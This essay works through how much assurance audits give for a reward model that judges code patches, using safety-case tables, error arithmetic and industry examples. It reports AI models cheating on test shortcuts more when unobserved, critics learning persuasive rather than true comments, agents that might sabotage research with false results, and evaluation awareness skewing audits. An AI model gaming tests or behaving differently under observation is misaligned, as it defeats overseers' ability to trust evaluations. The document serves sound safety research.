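*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Together, the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), gives the same result and implies that no number of judges with this correlation would carry more information than about 4.8 independent ones. The errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Changing the type of automated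 judge may not solve this, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two types.

The company's reward model, coding model and critic could easily share a blind spot if they start from the same pretrained model. Training the coding model on the combined output of the reward model and the critic would make this worse, because the faults most likely to survive are the ones both miss.

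### The comparisons that remain

Suppose all this assistance works, and reviewers with a critic can judge 94% of comparisons. The approval rule becomes "score a patch by what the reviewers would conclude with the critic's help". This rule agrees with the intended rule on that 94% but can differ on the other 6%, and the five premises apply to that 6% just as they did to the original 30%.

The argument also applies to a critic, a model that points out faults to reviewers. If a company trains the critic on reviewers' ratings of its comments, the critic could learn either to report real faults or to write comments that reviewers find convincing. Both rules produce the same comments wherever reviewers can tell a real fault from an invented one. A reviewer who confirms a reported fault no longer needs to trust the critic, so the problem does not lead to an endless regress. Reviewers need to trust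 the critic only when it reports nothing.

The company may also misjudge the new limit of what its reviewers can check. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues studied were about as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones, so reviewers who say they can now judge a patch may be mistaken. The company can estimate how often this happens only by having specialists recheck a random sample, and the estimate will miss any faults the specialists overlook.

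In practice, the share of comparisons that evaluators cannot check doesn't have to be zero. If the company can accept an overall error rate of 2.5% and the rate on checkable comparisons is 2%, it can tolerate an uncheckable share of about 0.5% even if the reward model gets every one of those comparisons wrong. If the reward model does at least as well as a coin flip on them, the limit is about 1%. The company could reduce the uncheckable share partly by refusing to merge patches that its assisted reviewers cannot settle, though it would lose some good patches.

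This reply is sound if a wrong pick in the remainder does about as much harm as any other. A leak of customers' data does far more harm than a clumsy date function, so the company may need a much smaller share, or a separate limit for severe faults. The share can also grow. If training a coding model on the reward model's scores raises the share from 0.5% to 3%, the worst-case error rate rises from 2.5% to 4.9%, and the company would have to measure the share again to detect the change.

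## Stating the assurance that the evidence supports

However much the company spends on critics and specialists, it will have to decide whether to use a reward model that nobody has fully verified. The 98% accuracy figure applies only to comparisons like those in the audit, so an accurate statement of assurance also has to name the assumption the company makes about the 30% of comparisons its reviewers cannot check.

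### Writing the claim

Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power make statements like this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example from the UK AI Security Institute. It breaks each claim into smaller ones to be supported by evidence, and leaves a box in its diagram blank where there is no evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

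The company can do the same. Suppose its reward model had an error rate of 12% on the hidden-label test, in which specialists settled hard comparisons without showing the model their answers.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can check 70% of comparisons | Reviewers' reports, with specialists rechecking a sample | Reviewers usually know when they cannot judge a patch | Specialists overturn many confident verdicts |
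| The error rate on those comparisons is about 2%, and below 2.9% with 95% confidence | 20 errors in an audit of 1,000 | The audit is a random sample of daily use, and its verdicts are right | The coding model changes, or the reward model responds to signs of an audit |
| The error rate on the other 30% is at most 12% | The hidden-label test | Daily memory patches are no harder for the reward model than the test patches | A new kind of planted fault fools it more often, or too many logged leaks trace back to its picks |
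| At most 5.0% of all picks are wrong | Arithmetic on the three claims above, using 2% for checkable comparisons | All the assumptions above | The defeat of any claim above |
| The reward model follows the intended rule on patches nobody can judge | None | | |

The company should keep the final row, because a reader who sees only the first four might assume that somebody had established intent capture.

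A defeater is useful only if someone can look for it. "The reward model might be misaligned" is too vague to test, but "the reward model responds to signs of an audit" suggests an experiment. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a similar experiment on two Anthropic models that write code. In a test environment with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An audit that included the line would therefore have understated this kind of cheating by Fable 5.2 nearly fivefold. peralice calls the work tentative, and nobody has shown that reward models react this way.

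### How the total depends on the assumption

The 5.0% figure comes from 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12%. The table shows how it changes with what the company is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Wrong picks, as a share of all comparisons |
|---|---|
| None about uncheckable comparisons | 1.4% to 31.4% |
| The error rate on them is at most 12% | 1.4% to 5.0% |
| It is at most 18.7% | 1.4% to 7.0% |
| None, but the reward model declines to score the comparisons on which a second model disagrees with it | 1.4% to 26.0% |
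| The same, and the error rate on the uncheckable comparisons it still scores is at most 12% | 1.4% to 4.4% |

If the hidden-label test contained 100 comparisons and the reward model got 12 wrong, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate for comparisons like those is 18.7%, which allows for sampling error. If the test was that small, the company should probably quote 7.0% rather than 5.0%. Neither figure accounts for any difference between the memory patches and the test patches, which can't be calculated from the test results.

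Declining to score the uncheckable comparisons on which the two reward models disagree has limited benefit. If they disagree on 18% of the uncheckable comparisons, 5.4% of all comparisons go unscored. The other 82% of the uncheckable comparisons, which are 24.6% of all comparisons, are still scored, and their error rate still rests on the assumption.

The 12% error rate may not apply to the comparisons that the reward model still scores. Out of 100 uncheckable comparisons, it might decline the 18 where the second model disagrees with it and make all 12 of its mistakes on the other 82, which would be an error rate of 14.6%. The company can avoid this by calculating the hidden-label error rate only on the test comparisons where the two models agree.

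Someone also has to handle the comparisons that the reward model declines. At 10,000 comparisons a year, the model would decline 540, which would take more than ten years of specialist work at a week each. If ordinary reviewers decide instead and choose the worse patch one time in five, they add about 1.1 percentage points of error. Leaving the old code in place often takes the least work.

### Uses that tolerate the uncertainty

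Whether a range of 1.4% to 7.0% is good enough depends on the job. Suppose the reward model saves reviewers ten minutes per comparison, and a wrong pick takes two hours to find and undo. Ignoring the mistakes that reviewers would have made themselves, the company loses time only if more than 8.3% of picks are wrong, which would require an error rate above about 23% on uncheckable comparisons. The company does not need to know that rate precisely, and a test that puts it below 18.7% leaves some room for the memory patches to be harder than the test.

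The calculation changes if a wrong pick can leak customers' data. Of 10,000 comparisons, 3,000 are uncheckable, and a 12% error rate on those means 360 wrong picks. If one in 100 of these causes a leak that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $3.6 million, while the time saved is worth about $170,000 at $100 an hour. Even at a 2% error rate, the expected loss is $600,000. More evidence about the reward model would not make this use worthwhile, so the company has to make each mistake less costly or keep the reward model away from that code.

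Three limits on use make partial assurance more acceptable:

- **Reversible decisions.** The company can undo a wrong pick, and somebody will notice that it needs undoing. A switch that restores the old code is no help against a leak that nobody has seen.
- **Weak optimization against the score.** The reward model chooses between two patches, or among a few, so patches that exploit its mistakes stay about as rare as they were in the test. Reinforcement learning removes this protection.
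- **Re-auditing as outcomes arrive.** The company traces failures back to the picks that caused them and decides in advance how many would defeat the claim.

The threshold for the last of these depends on how often wrong picks produce visible failures. Under the 12% claim, at most about 360 picks a year on uncheckable comparisons are wrong. If past incidents suggest that one wrong pick in ten produces a visible failure within a year, the company should expect at most about 36 traced failures, and 50 would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would be reassuring only if the one-in-ten estimate is right. If wrong picks almost never produce visible failures, finding none is very weak evidence for the claim.

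*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case of re-auditing. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before resigning, objects to depending on this cycle because it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). His objection is strongest where a single failure does serious harm, and weak where the failure is easily reversed, such as the loss of a dashboard that the company can restore in a minute.

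Applied to the company's possible uses, the limits give these answers:

| Use of the reward model | Would the company notice and undo a wrong pick? | Is the partial assurance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two patches a reviewer reads first | Usually, because the reviewer reads both | Yes, even if 31.4% of picks are wrong |
| Merging changes to an internal dashboard | Usually within days | Yes, if the 12% assumption is roughly right |
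| Training a coding model by reinforcement learning | Only if it keeps testing the new patches | No, because the test covered patches from before training |
| Merging changes to code that handles customers' data | Perhaps after years | No |
| Judging whether research on AI safety is sound | Perhaps never | No |

Reward models are most commonly used for reinforcement learning, so the answer of "no" matters most in practice. The company can still use the scores for training, but it has to periodically draw new comparisons from the trained model, have specialists judge a sample of them, and stop training if the error rate exceeds a limit set in advance. Its assurance then applies only up to the most recent check.

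### Whether internal evidence is necessary

Researchers disagree about whether developers need evidence from inside the network. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that behavioral tests of alignment are weak because a model with the goal of passing can behave well while developers are testing it. He proposed instead requiring developers to show that they understand the model they have trained. His objection to behavioral tests applies less directly to a reward model, which can follow the approval rule without having any goals.

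Marks reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that fits reward models better. Developers train on scores that resemble evaluators' approval, and the models that evaluators rate highest do not all behave as intended. Anyone who relies on behavioral evidence must therefore argue that training is unlikely to produce a bad model that scores as well as a good one, and Marks finds the existing arguments for this far from airtight. His case for internal evidence applies only when nobody can tell the good model from the bad one by their outputs, and he thinks debate and step-by-step checking may work well in practice until then.

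Santos-Grueiro considers behavioral tests useful for finding concrete failures and for bounding how often a model misbehaves under the tested conditions. But singling out one model from all those that would have passed requires information beyond inputs and outputs. This conclusion is about verification, and a company that only wants to bound its losses may not care which of those models it has, as long as the losses from every plausible one would be acceptable.

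Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that internal evidence can provide that much assurance. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current tools capture a network's computation imperfectly, so failing to find a bad mechanism does not show that there is none. He considers behavioral methods unreliable too, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defense. The difficulties with labeling features and explaining even tiny networks support his view.

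The value of such a portfolio depends on whether its parts fail together. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its reward model follows the approval rule. The hidden-label test would catch 70% of such models, a probe would catch 60%, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If both find nothing and their failures are independent, the chance that the model follows the approval rule falls to 4.9%. If the probe misses every model that the test misses, the chance is 11.4%, the same as with the test alone. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues think a safety case could be decent despite flaws in each of its arguments if the arguments are independent.

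Christiano's position starts from the stakes. In his 2021 work on low-stakes alignment, which Buhl and colleagues describe, a setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Developers can then keep retraining a model while people use it and correct its mistakes as they appear, without first certifying how it will behave everywhere. If any one decision can cost at most ρ, k decisions pass before retraining and T is the total number of decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

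ρ × k × √T.

With ρ = $200, k = 10 and a million decisions, this comes to about $2 million, or $2 per decision, ignoring a constant factor. If one decision can cost $1 million, ten decisions could cost $10 million before the first retraining, so the setting is not low-stakes.

The guarantee assumes a perfect training objective. If the company retrains on its reviewers' verdicts, the reviewers will approve patch A every time and retraining will never correct the mistake. Christiano's approach therefore removes the need to certify behavior in advance, but it still requires a signal that correctly identifies the errors that matter. The company has such a signal for failures that surface quickly in its logs. It has none for leaks that stay hidden, and for those it can rely on internal evidence, find a better way to check patches, or not use the reward model.

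### Safety cases in practice

Buhl and colleagues show how much a full safety case has to assume. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
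3. Continued training during use keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim faces the same difficulty the company has with memory patches, because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which the debaters explore every possible argument and human judges rule on all of them. This process would be impractical to run, and it gives true answers only if the judges have no large systematic bias. They suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but list as a defeater that the results may not generalize to fields where nobody can verify the answers. The gap between checkable and uncheckable outputs therefore remains, but the safety case states it as an assumption that critics can challenge.

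For the fourth claim, the company limits what the agent can do. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours, and sends back a report like a research paper. The company then resets everything. It uses the report only if the report passes several separate debates, a safeguard that is much weaker if the judges share a bias.

Buhl and colleagues also ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. For an agent whose false results matter only in combination, the number might be large. For patch A it is one, so an error rate of 5.0% or even 0.5% is not enough to decide whether the company can accept the risk. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch, partly because nobody knows how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

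OpenAI has moved toward safety cases for its own training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not expect them to be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines ask developers to review training data, improve the graders that score outputs, and set thresholds that block a run if models recognize tests too often. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

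Several of the guidelines correspond to parts of the company's table. Reviewers write down dissents and residual risks, which work like defeaters. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that each senior reviewer should be able to veto a run. It adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use for grading. A company with a faulty reward model would need a record of those uses to find the patches and models that the reward model had influenced.

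*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), a commentary on the guidelines, praises the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One concern it raises is that the guidelines work by listing items. A list of residual risks has the same weakness as the company's list of rival rules, because it includes only what somebody thought of.

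By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This resembles the company's choice to limit its reward model to reversible decisions. But OpenAI expects alignment and system-level controls to matter more as a model gains broader access, so its argument depends more on alignment when mistakes can reach more people.

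Outside assessors may test some of these claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will examine four stated claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. It has promised to publish its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not assess. Goodfire will study the models' internals.

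Anthropic publishes its conclusions alongside reasons to doubt the tests behind them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to a separate risk report for the argument. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe and that this weakens behavioral evidence about alignment. Anthropic plans to maintain parallel lines of argument for that reason.

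According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that investigators with interpretability tools found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that this affects its confidence, but complains that the card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness makes behavior look better or worse, or by how much. In the terms of the company's table, Anthropic has identified a defeater and counted how often it appears, but has not estimated its effect on the result. peralice's comparison of 34% with 7% gives a rough estimate of that kind for one shortcut in one environment.
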